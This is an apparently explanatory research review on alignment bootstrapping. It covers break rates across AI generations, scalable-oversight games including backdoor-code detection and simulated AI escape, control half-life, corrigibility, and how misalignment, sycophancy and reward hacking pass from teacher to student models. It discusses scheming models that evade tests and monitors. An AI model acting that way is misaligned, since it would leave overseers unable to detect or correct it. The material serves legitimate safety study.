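In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how independent the available methods are. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten will fail once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten will fail 10% of the time, and the other nine add nothing to the first. Even if they otherwise fail independently, a 1% chance of some circumstance that defeats every protection would raise the risk of all ten failing to about 1%.

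They examined seven methods for training or designing safer AI and asked which general problems could cause each one to fail. The table shows their conclusions on five of the seven problems.

| Method | Too costly to adopt | AI learns to deceive early | AI systems collude | Judging work is no easier than doing it | Training generalises dangerously |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
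| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

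The three cheapest and most established methods, in the top rows, share most of their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering overlap much less, since dangerous generalisation is the only problem in the table that could make both fail. Dung and Mai want more research on combining these two, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

They call the analysis exploratory, and their verdicts are their own judgements, not based on experiments. Some are doubtful. For example, they mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but say in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They also leave out safety tests and monitoring, which provide most of the evidence for a safety assessment. Somebody would need to do the same analysis for those, to find out which ones a model could defeat just by recognising that it is being tested.

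Their approach still helps developers choose the next check, which should be the one that catches the most misaligned models the existing checks miss. Suppose the existing checks miss 10% of misaligned models. A new check that misses the same 10% adds nothing. A cruder check that misses 40%, independently of the others, reduces the share that escapes from 10% to 4%. The cruder check is the better addition, but a developer that ranked checks only by their individual accuracy would choose the other one.

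However, diversity can mean giving up capability. Scientist AI has the fewest weaknesses in the table, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai doubt that competing private companies would accept this, and think publicly funded projects would be better placed to try it.

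## What failure rate per generation breaks the chain?

Even a developer that chooses its checks well may pass a misaligned system, and alignment bootstrapping repeats this risk with every generation. The break rate is the probability that a generation is misaligned, its misalignment goes undetected, and it ends the chain for good. Even a small break rate can add up to a large risk over a series of generations.

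### Survival over many generations

In the simplest case, every generation has the same break rate p, and what happens in one generation doesn't affect the others. The probability that the chain survives n generations is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Break rate | 5 generations | 10 generations | 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

A 90% chance of surviving ten generations requires a break rate of about 1% per generation, and a 99% chance requires about 0.1%. When the break rate is small, the total risk is roughly the break rate times the number of generations. A developer that wants to build twice as many generations for the same total risk therefore has to halve the break rate.

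No developer could confirm a failure rate of 1% from its own track record, because it would need about 300 generations without a break to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%. Ten would show only that the rate was below about 26%, assuming the developer would notice a break. It has to estimate the rate from tests and arguments, which can mislead it in all the ways the previous section described.

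The break rate also depends on how much people use each generation. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, because very rare failures add up over millions of uses. Suppose a generation takes a million actions, any of which could cause a permanent loss of control. To keep the break rate at 1%, each action can have no more than about a 1 in 100 million chance of causing one. Most failures aren't permanent, though, and failures people can fix don't count towards the break rate. One way to lower the rate is therefore to give each generation fewer opportunities to do something irreversible.

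### Catching and repairing faults

A developer can test each attempt at building N+1 and try again when it finds a fault. Let f be the share of attempts that are faulty and c the share of those faults that the checks catch. If the developer keeps trying until an attempt passes, and any fault that slips through ends the chain, the break rate is

p = f(1 − c) / (1 − fc)

The fraction is the chance that an attempt is faulty and passes, divided by the chance that an attempt passes, whether or not it is faulty.

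Suppose 20% of attempts are faulty and the checks catch 95% of the faults. Out of 100 attempts, the checks catch 19 faulty ones and pass the other 81, one of which is faulty, so the break rate is about 1.2% per generation. The chain has about an 88% chance of surviving ten generations, and the developer should expect to make about 2.3 repairs along the way.

| Faulty attempts | Faults caught | Break rate | Survival over 10 generations | Expected repairs |
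|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 20% | 11% | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 11% | 31% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 95% | 1.2% | 88% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.25% | 98% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.55% | 95% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 95% | 4.8% | 61% | 9.0 |

Halving the number of faulty attempts lowers the break rate about as much as halving the share of faults that the checks miss. Better alignment methods also reduce the number of repairs, whereas better checks slightly increase it.

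False alarms take time and also make a break more likely. If the checks also wrongly reject 10% of sound attempts, the expected number of repairs rises from 2.3 to 3.7. The break rate rises from 1.2% to 1.4%, because every extra attempt is another chance for the checks to miss a fault.

Each repair takes time, which has to come from the developer's lead or from faster safety work. The average is 2.3 repairs per chain, but about one chain in nine would need five or more. If a developer has time for only three repairs over the ten generations, and after that deploys each new system even when the checks find a fault in it, the chance of survival falls from 88% to 69%, although the checks are as accurate as before.

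The calculation assumes that developers stop using a system once they find a fault in it, but this doesn't happen automatically. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models repeatedly rewrite small programs that check whether a user has permission to do something. After several rounds, the researchers changed the permission rules, which made some of the programs unsafe. New tests revealed the problem, but a selection system that still relied on the old scores kept an unsafe program in use in 22 of 48 runs, even though it had a correct alternative stored in all 22.

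In another experiment, sometimes the current program and all its proposed replacements failed the tests. In every such case, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while going back to the original program restored safety. Repairs also tended to work better when the AI started from the original program instead of the failed one, though the advantage varied between models.

These were small programs with a known correct version to return to, which a developer of advanced AI may not have. Even so, if one in ten of the faults that the checks catch stayed in use anyway, the break rate in the main example would rise from 1.2% to 3.5%, and the chance of the chain surviving ten generations would fall to 70%.

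Developers could also go wrong by trusting small improvements in a score. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) studied AI agents that repeatedly revised their own prompts, memory and tools. When an agent kept every change that raised its test score, on average 45.59% of the changes it kept either brought no real improvement or made the agent worse. A stricter statistical test reduced this share to 2.78%.

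Stricter tests don't always lead to a better final result. *TAME* (2026) cites an analysis by Hu and Tang in which the statistical tests they tried led to no better final scores than keeping whatever scored higher. This makes sense for ordinary performance, because later improvements can outweigh a bad change. Developers have more reason to use strict tests for alignment than for capability, because no later improvement can outweigh a permanent break in the chain.

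### When the break rate changes

If the break rate stays constant, the chain will eventually break, however low the rate is. This may not matter to a developer that plans to build ten generations and stop. A chain could survive indefinitely if its break rate fell quickly enough. For this, the rates of all future generations must add up to a finite total, and none can reach 100%.

| Break rate, starting at 5% | 5 generations | 10 generations | 20 generations | For ever |
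|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles each generation | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stays the same | 77% | 60% | 36% | 0% |
| 5% divided by the generation's number | 89% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
| Halves each generation | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the failure rate starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the rates add up to 10%, and about 90% of such chains survive for ever. The first generation accounts for half of that total, so extra checking helps most at the start. If the rate is instead 5% divided by the generation's number, the total grows without limit and the chain eventually breaks, but it still has a 69% chance of surviving 1,000 generations. For a chain of realistic length, the first few rates matter much more than whether it could last for ever.

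Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, build a falling error rate into the tests themselves. Their method lets an AI system change itself only if a statistical test shows an improvement, and each test uses up part of a fixed error budget. One way to divide the budget is

error allowed in test k = δ / (k(k + 1))

where δ is the total budget. If δ is 5%, the first test may wrongly approve a change with a probability of 2.5%, the second with 0.8% and the third with 0.4%. However many tests there are, the chance of ever approving a change that isn't an improvement stays below 5%. The tests don't have to be independent of one another for this to hold.

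Later tests need more comparisons, but the number grows slowly. Suppose a change raises a score by 5 percentage points, and the developer wants a 90% chance of recognising the improvement. By the formula Wu and colleagues give, about 9,500 comparisons are enough for the first test, about 14,700 for the tenth and about 20,100 for the hundredth.

Without such a budget, errors accumulate quickly. In one of the paper's simulations, a system adopted every change that did well on a quick screen of eight tasks. Within 40 rounds, 76.5% of runs had adopted at least one change that brought no improvement. A constant error rate of only about 3.6% per round would produce the same share.

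A developer can't apply this method directly to scheming. The guarantee covers a score that people can measure, and a scheming model might score well without being aligned. It also requires an evaluator that the system can't alter, whereas alignment bootstrapping gives each generation more influence over how people evaluate the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that developers must recheck the earlier guarantees when a revised system selects its successors. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) tries to correct for one such problem, where a change can alter the conditions under which people judge it. But Wu and colleagues note that it doesn't prove that the combined method is safe.

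A chain can also last if later generations correct earlier faults. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper on linking small language models together, uses the same survival formula to show how errors build up when each model works on the previous one's output. It adds that correcting stages can keep the total error bounded for a chain of any length if they correct more errors than they make. If 5% of generations introduced a fault and each later generation had a 50% chance of removing it, about 91% of generations would be aligned in the long run. Correction could work for honest mistakes, but a scheming generation would try to stop its successors from correcting the fault.

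### One failure shared by every generation

The discussion so far assumes that each generation carries its own separate risk. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that a fully automated chain is closer to a single risk. Once people have set up the first system and withdrawn, that system is either aligned with humanity or not, and people contribute nothing afterwards that could change the outcome. The argument is weaker if people keep checking each generation, because they can still bring in new information.

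The table compares three chains with the same 10% risk in the first generation. In the middle one, the developer doesn't know the break rate but thinks 1% and 19% are equally likely.

| Type of risk | 1 generation | 5 generations | 10 generations | 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 10% risk in each generation | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| Constant rate of either 1% or 19% | 90% | 65% | 51% | 42% |
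| Single 10% risk, shared by all | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A developer that is unsure about its break rate will be too pessimistic about long chains if it uses the average. In the middle row, most chains with the high rate break early, while those with the low rate usually last. If the generations all share one risk, the length of the chain makes no difference.

A shared risk is less reassuring than it looks in the bottom row. The developer has to get the first generation right, and adding reviewers who all make the same mistakes won't help, just as adding safety methods that fail together doesn't help.

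Current AI systems can share most of their mistakes. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, a vote among 15 workers running on Claude Sonnet was wrong 14.5% of the time, while the average worker was wrong 14.7% of the time. If the workers had made independent errors at that rate, a simple majority would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for ways an AI could change itself many times without adding a new risk of catastrophe each time. They suggested something like mathematical proof, which would concentrate the risk in the axioms. If the axioms are true, a thousand proofs are as safe as one. They considered statistical testing unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, because each test adds its own chance of error.

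Yudkowsky acknowledged that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. Today's developers depend mainly on the statistical testing that he and Herreshoff wanted to avoid. Their distinction is still useful because it separates two ways to make a long chain safer. A developer can reduce the new risk in each generation or study the assumptions that all generations share.

### Measuring oversight with games

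All the break rates above are invented. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate such rates from experiments. They had AI models play games in which one model, the overseer, tried to catch or stop another. They then calculated what would happen if each overseen system became the overseer of a stronger one.

They rated the models using Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win:

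P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the overseer's rating and H is the rating of the AI it oversees. With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

Each model had a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in each game. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how the game ratings rose with general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points above the first overseer's, using the best number of steps for each game.

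| Game | Overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap | Side that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% | Overseen AI |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Overseer |

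The estimates did not suggest reliable oversight at this distance in any of the four games. Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge could be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. For comparison, US safety standards limit the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core to 1 in 10,000 a year.

The 400-point estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data, since the general ratings of the tested models spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their malicious changes worked. The overseer was no less likely to spot a working change when a more capable model had written it, so the result is less worrying than it first appears.

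### How many steps are best?

Alignment bootstrapping assumes that several small steps are safer than one large one. Engels and colleagues show when this is true. If general ability improves both sides of a game at the same rate, point for point, the chance that all n steps succeed is

P(n) = (1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400))⁻ⁿ

A, the general gap, is how much more capable the final system is than the first overseer. D, the domain gap, is how much better the final system is at evading oversight than the first overseer is at overseeing.

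Suppose A is 800 and D is 0. The final system is far more capable overall than the first overseer, but only as good at evading oversight as the first overseer is at catching it. One step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 83% and five steps 88%. With more than five steps, the chance of success falls.

In this example, even when an overseer and the system it oversees have the same general ability, the overseer has an 800-point advantage in the game, so it wins 99% of the time. Dividing the increase in ability into more steps makes each step easier, but each still has at least about a 1% risk of failure. Once the steps are small, making them smaller barely reduces the risk per step, while each extra step adds about another 1% to the total risk.

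The size of the overseer's advantage matters a lot. The next table keeps the 800-point climb and varies the advantage the overseer would have against a system of equal general ability.

| Number of steps | 800-point advantage | 400-point advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 87% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 88% | 33% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85% | 23% | Below 0.01% |
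| 20 | 78% | 9% | Practically zero |

When the overseer has no advantage, splitting the climb into smaller steps lowers the chance of success. Smaller steps are easier to win, but the overseer's chance of winning each one never exceeds 50%, which isn't enough to make up for having to win more of them. A single step is therefore the best choice, though it succeeds only 1% of the time. A developer in this position would do better to improve its oversight, or not to build the final system at all.

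Engels and colleagues prove that when the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches about one for every 174 points of general ability. An 800-point climb would then be best split into four or five steps. Very small steps therefore aren't necessarily the safest, even ignoring the time they take.

The overseer's advantage can also change as general capability rises. Suppose the overseer starts with a 400-point advantage, but each point of general capability adds 1.5 points to the overseen system's skill and only 1 to the overseer's. Five equal steps would then all succeed about 2% of the time instead of 33%. The first step would succeed 72% of the time and the last only 28%, so a developer that judged the plan by its first step would be far too optimistic.

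Backdoor Code shows a similar pattern. The overseer does better at low levels of ability, but the overseen AI gains more as both improve. Two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for larger gaps. In the other three games, where the overseer gains more as both improve, the best number of steps rises with the gap.

### The control half-life

Engels and colleagues also ask how long people would keep control if they had to repeat the whole process of oversight. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of causing a permanent loss of control, and a new attempt takes place after every interval τ. The control half-life is the time until the chance of still being in control has fallen to 50%:

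half-life = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

The five-step climb in the first example fails about 12% of the time. The half-life would be about 5.6 years if developers made such a climb once a year, and about 1.4 years if they made one every three months.

The same formula works for single generations. With a break rate of 1.2%, the half-life is about 56 generations. That is 28 years if a new generation arrives every six months, but less than five years if one arrives every month. Faster generations therefore shorten the time people can expect to stay in control, unless the break rate also falls. A developer that reports only its risk per generation could appear equally safe in both cases.

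The half-life calculation assumes that each generation has the same, independent risk of breaking the chain. If the risk starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the chain has no half-life, because its chance of survival never falls to 50%. The same is true if the only risk is a single 10% risk shared by all generations.

### How far the game results can be trusted

Engels and colleagues measured each game as a single step and calculated the longer chains by multiplying. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors build up faster or more slowly. Playing an escaping AI in a story also doesn't show that a model could escape. They prompted the models to deceive, and a model trained to be deceptive might behave differently.

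The calculation also assumes that winning a game makes the overseen system trustworthy. Catching a malicious change in a program shows that something is wrong with the system that wrote it, but somebody still has to build a better one. The games measure something like the share of faults caught, and the calculation leaves out repair.

A single game may also understate what an overseer can do over time. An overseer that catches a dishonest system in only 10% of games would have an 88% chance of catching it at least once in 20 independent games. Repeated games help when early failures do little harm and the system can't adapt to being watched, but not if the first successful escape is permanent.

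The models date from early 2025 or before, and today's systems are much more capable, so we can't infer much about current oversight from the exact percentages. The method is more useful, because a developer could repeat the measurements with its own models and realistic tasks to find out whether its overseers' advantage is growing or shrinking as both sides improve.

Later papers have cited the study, but none appears to have tested a full nested chain, in which each overseen system goes on to oversee the next. Claude Sonnet 5's work on Claude Opus 4.8 covered one small step, and people supplied the tests. A proper test would need several steps in a row and an independent way to check whether the final system was aligned. Researchers could start with weak models that they have deliberately given hidden faults, since they would know what the faults were and a break in the chain would do no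 harm.

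## Do alignment errors shrink or grow from one generation to the next?

The break rate includes only failures that end the chain. A generation can also be slightly misaligned, still do useful work, and pass some of its faults on to its successor. Supporters of alignment bootstrapping hope that these faults will be corrected over time if the start is good enough. Critics expect the errors to build up, or expect that nobody will be able to recognise them.

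### Basins of corrigibility and good deference

Christiano gave the best-known version of the hope that errors will shrink in *Corrigibility* (2017). An AI is corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes and stay in control. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences would persist or get worse, but a corrigible agent would build successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want the next system to know them better.

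Many imperfect starting points could therefore lead to the same good outcome, which Christiano calls a broad basin of attraction. A series of such systems would correct small alignment errors along the way, so one small error would not make the whole series fail.

The argument makes three main assumptions:

- **The AI can predict what its overseer would object to.** Christiano thinks it is easier to tell that a plan would mislead somebody than to invent the plan, so this should improve as AI becomes more capable.
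- **The AI is corrigible because its overseer wants it to be.** If it cooperates only because it shares people's long-term goals, a slight difference in those goals could turn it into an adversary.
- **No generation changes too much at once.** Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind could still push it out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned in training may fail in unfamiliar situations.

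Yudkowsky has argued that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a rule it reconsiders. Experiments could help settle this, but there have been few. Wilbin reports that Max Harms, who wants to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, says essentially no empirical work has tested that idea.

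Greenblatt and Stastny set a more demanding standard in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). An AI is in the "basin of good deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors better in all three ways, while avoiding catastrophe. Corrigibility isn't enough, because a well-meaning AI could still make a disastrous decision. The AI also has to improve its successors well when people can't check its work, while handling external risk. People could handle some areas, such as strategy, until a later generation was ready.

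Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this basin exists but less sure how hard it is to enter. They tentatively put the chance of success after a good start at over 90%, even with only about a month of lead time. This estimate is a personal judgement, and it leaves out much of the difficulty because they assume researchers have already ruled out scheming in the first AI systems they defer to.

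### An equation for inherited error

A simple equation makes the disagreement more precise. Let e(n) be the size of a generation's alignment error on some scale. The error in the next generation is

e(n+1) = r × e(n) + s

where r is the share of the old error that it inherits and s is the new error that arises while building it. Suppose that the first generation has an error of 1 and that s is also 1.

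| Share passed on (r) | 5th successor | 7th successor | 10th successor | 20th successor | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | Levels off at 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 21 | Grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 18.5 | 64.0 | Grows faster and faster |

When r is below 1, the error levels off at s/(1 − r). It doesn't disappear, because each generation adds new error while correcting some of the old. If an error of 10 makes a system dangerous, an r of 0.8 keeps the chain safe, but with an r of 0.95 the error passes 10 at the thirteenth successor.

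*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a 1% loss of safety per generation, too small for monitoring to detect, compounds to a 40% loss after 50 generations. This calculation assumes that no generation repairs any of the damage, which Christiano disputes.

With a constant r below 1, the error settles at the same level however large it starts, so the equation leaves out the edge of the basin, beyond which errors keep growing. Suppose r is 0.8 for errors below 10 and 1.2 for larger ones, because a badly misaligned system no longer tries to correct itself. A chain that starts at 9 will settle at 5, while one that starts at 11 will reach about 14 in the next generation and keep getting worse. A chain that has already settled at 5 could also rise above 10 if a new training method added an error of 7 in one generation.

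New errors may also get larger as AI takes on harder work with less supervision. If r stays at 0.8 but s rises by 10% each generation, the error passes 10 at the twelfth successor. A developer would need to know how r and s change as well as their current values.

### How to measure r and s

A developer could give one copy of a model a known fault and have it help train a successor, then have a sound copy do the same. The share passed on is

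r = (fault in the faulty copy's successor − fault in the sound copy's successor) / (fault in the faulty copy − fault in the sound copy)

If the sound copy has no faults, any fault in its successor is new error, s. Repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger faults would show whether r rises as the error grows, and so whether the basin has an edge. Repeating it over several generations would show whether s is growing.

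The tests have to be different from those used to correct the model, since training against a test can hide a fault without removing it. They also have to cover conditions the model hasn't yet encountered. In the permission-checking experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 22 of the 24 programs GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised were unsafe once the rules changed, although they had passed every earlier test. A developer measuring s before the change would have put it at zero.

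Nobody appears to have tested whether alignment errors shrink or grow when one generation of AI designs and trains the next. The closest evidence comes from distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher".

### Faults passed from teacher to student

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

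1. Researchers tell the teacher to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers.
2. A filter removes any answer that contains something other than numbers.
3. The student trains on the numbers without ever seeing the instruction about cats.
4. When researchers ask for its favourite animal, the student often says that it is the cat.

Student models have picked up misalignment in the same way, from numbers, code or written reasoning. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that misalignment could pass this way from one generation to the next even if the training data contained no misaligned outputs, which would make the misalignment hard to detect.

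Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report results in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that allow a rough estimate of r. They made a teacher that gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. They then trained students, which started as copies of the original, on two sets of harmless prompts, one covering a broad range of topics and the other made up of maths problems.

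| How the student learned | Misaligned answers, broad prompts | Estimated r | Misaligned answers, maths | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 0.66 | 25.6% | 0.25 |
| Writing answers for the teacher to score | 67.2% | 0.79 | 24.5% | 0.23 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities for each word | 71.5% | 0.85 | 31.8% | 0.33 |

The middle method is the most surprising, because the student never trained on anything the teacher wrote. In a related experiment, the researchers also removed any misaligned answers the student produced during training, and the student still ended up just as misaligned.

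All the estimates are below 1, so a fault that spread only in this way would fade. The teacher gave misaligned answers about 77 percentage points more often than the original model. Even at the highest rate in the table, this excess would fall to about 33 points after five generations. However, each student here began as an aligned model and was trained only briefly, whereas in alignment bootstrapping, N could influence most of N+1's training.

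Askin and colleagues also tried the reverse, training misaligned students with an aligned teacher. All three methods brought the students back almost to the original model's level. Alignment therefore transferred more completely than misalignment, as one would expect from Christiano's ravine. The researchers suggest this may be because the models had already had extensive safety training, so they had aligned behavior to return to. The result also depended on having an aligned teacher, which a developer with a misaligned generation N might lack.

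Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable way for traits to spread. In their experiments, it appeared only when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common shortcut called LoRA, and not when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals and similar topics when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them.

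Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so full training might give lower estimates of r. But Nief and colleagues studied harmless preferences in small open models, and they couldn't examine OpenAI's undisclosed fine-tuning method, with which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably. The students in these experiments usually started from the same weights as their teachers. If a developer trained N+1 from scratch, N might no longer pass on faults by this hidden route, but it could still do so through the data it wrote and the tests it designed.

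### When models train on their own output

A model can also act as its own teacher. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies methods that train a model to agree with itself across different samples or wordings. These methods appeal to developers because they need few human labels. Africa and Mani trained various faults into seven open models, producing 108 faulty models, and then applied consistency training in 602 runs.

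| Fault | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Broad misalignment caused by narrow training | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

A single r can't describe these results, because the same training reduced some faults and strengthened others. Africa and Mani think the effect depends on how coherent the fault is. Reward hacking took many forms, so consistency training tended to reduce it. Sycophantic answers nearly all followed the same pattern of agreement and praise, which the training reinforced.

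They didn't test scheming but expect it to be coherent too. If they are right, the most dangerous fault could also be one of the most likely to survive. In their tests, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in a base model but hardly changed in models that had already learned from human feedback, so developers might be able to prevent some inherited faults by correcting them before self-training begins.

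Errors can also grow when the first model looks safe. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, took two models that refused or safely answered each of 20 harmful requests. They added the word "Excellent" to each request, recorded each model's answers, and trained that model to respond the same way without the added word. The updated model then became the teacher for the next round.

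The models gave safe answers at first but gradually became unsafe. On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, one model's compliance rose from 26% to 94% and the other's from 31% to 97%. They remained as good at maths and following instructions, so capability tests alone would not have revealed the problem. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 32 billion parameters.

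The researchers suspect that the extra word slightly changed the first few words of each answer, and that every round of training amplified the change. The figures come from the rounds that did the most damage, leaving out models that had started producing nonsense. Training on specially selected harmless prompts caused the problem, but training on randomly chosen ones didn't. A developer would also easily notice a model that agreed to 94% of harmful requests, so a fault that grew the same way but didn't show up in standard tests would be more worrying.

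Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, offer a theory of when repeated distillation preserves safety. They describe a model's ability to tell ordinary requests from hazardous ones with a single number, K:

K = ln(R / (1 − R)) + ln(S / (1 − S))

R is the share of ordinary requests a model answers, and S is the share of hazardous requests it refuses. Data from an earlier experiment gave a K of about 3.5. A model with that K could answer 85% of ordinary requests and refuse 85% of hazardous ones. If its developer made it refuse 95% of hazardous requests, it would answer only about 63% of ordinary ones.

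Over many generations, the theory allows three outcomes. K can fall to zero, settle at a stable level, or survive only if the first teacher's K is above a threshold. The third outcome can occur when new students lean strongly towards answering everything or refusing everything before they learn from a teacher. Nobody has tested the multi-generation part of the theory. It also assumes that each student is smaller than its teacher, whereas alignment bootstrapping needs each generation to be more capable than the last.

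Newer commercial models aren't always safer than older ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared how often harmful prompts succeeded against older and newer models from four families. The success rate rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. These figures can't be used to separate r from s, because people did much of the alignment work and changed their methods between releases.

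### Trusting a successor nobody can predict

Besides inheriting faults, a generation may be unable to justify trusting its successor. If N could predict everything N+1 would do, N+1 would hardly be more capable, so N needs more general reasons to trust it. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The paper *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they understood how it searched for moves and had good reason to believe it would try to win.

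Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents examined this problem for an idealised AI that acts only on mathematical proof. A property "tiles" if each agent passes it on to the next. Suppose agent N will build its successor, N+1, only if it can prove that N+1's actions will be good. If N+1 will take any action it can prove to be good, then N has to prove that whatever N+1 proves is true.

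If generation N and its successor use the same axioms, N has to prove that its own reasoning is always right. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. If a system can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true", it can also prove X. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

N can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but that successor can approve only an even weaker one. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, makes the chain lose reasoning power with every generation even though nobody makes a mistake. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways around it. As Weaver explains in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each gives an endless series of agents that can justify activating the next without falling below a set level of reasoning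 power.

Fallenstein and Soares developed the problem further in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced. Later researchers have tried several other approaches:

- **Changing the logic.** *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) alters the standard rules for knowledge and belief so that an agent can reason about itself without contradiction.
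- **Using probabilities.** Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A reasoner of this kind can learn to trust its own future estimates. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch conditions under which agents that reason with probabilities would preserve their properties.
- **Proving each change.** Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, suggests letting a system modify itself only if the modification comes with a proof, so that chosen properties of the system would hold after every change.

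The Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent today's AI from judging a successor, because language models don't act only on proof. Their difficulty is the more practical one that nobody can yet write down "aligned" as a statement to prove. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* calls it an open question whether results about idealised agents will hold for language models that repeatedly revise how they improve themselves.

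### Can people trust AI to align AI?

Yudkowsky's main objection is that people can't train an AI to give good advice about alignment if they can't tell good advice from bad. Imagine a charity whose staff wrongly believe that powerful AI is decades away. Whenever it runs a contest for the best criticism of its views, the judges pick the most reassuring essay. An AI trained on the judges' ratings would learn to reassure them too. In the equation, nobody corrects this error in any generation, because nobody recognises it.

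Clymer's answer is to train AI to imitate how people improve their opinions, rather than their current opinions. Developers would check whether the AI responds to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. If it does, and it isn't scheming, it should eventually reach conclusions about as good as those people would reach with much more time. This is a good reply if sound reasoning is easier to recognise than a correct conclusion. But developers can check the AI's reasoning most reliably on questions whose answers they already know, and the charity's judges might also mistake good reasoning for bad.

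John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that combining safe parts doesn't generally produce a safe whole, so many aligned copies of N could still produce a dangerous N+1. Many copies working briefly also can't always replace one that works for a long time, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

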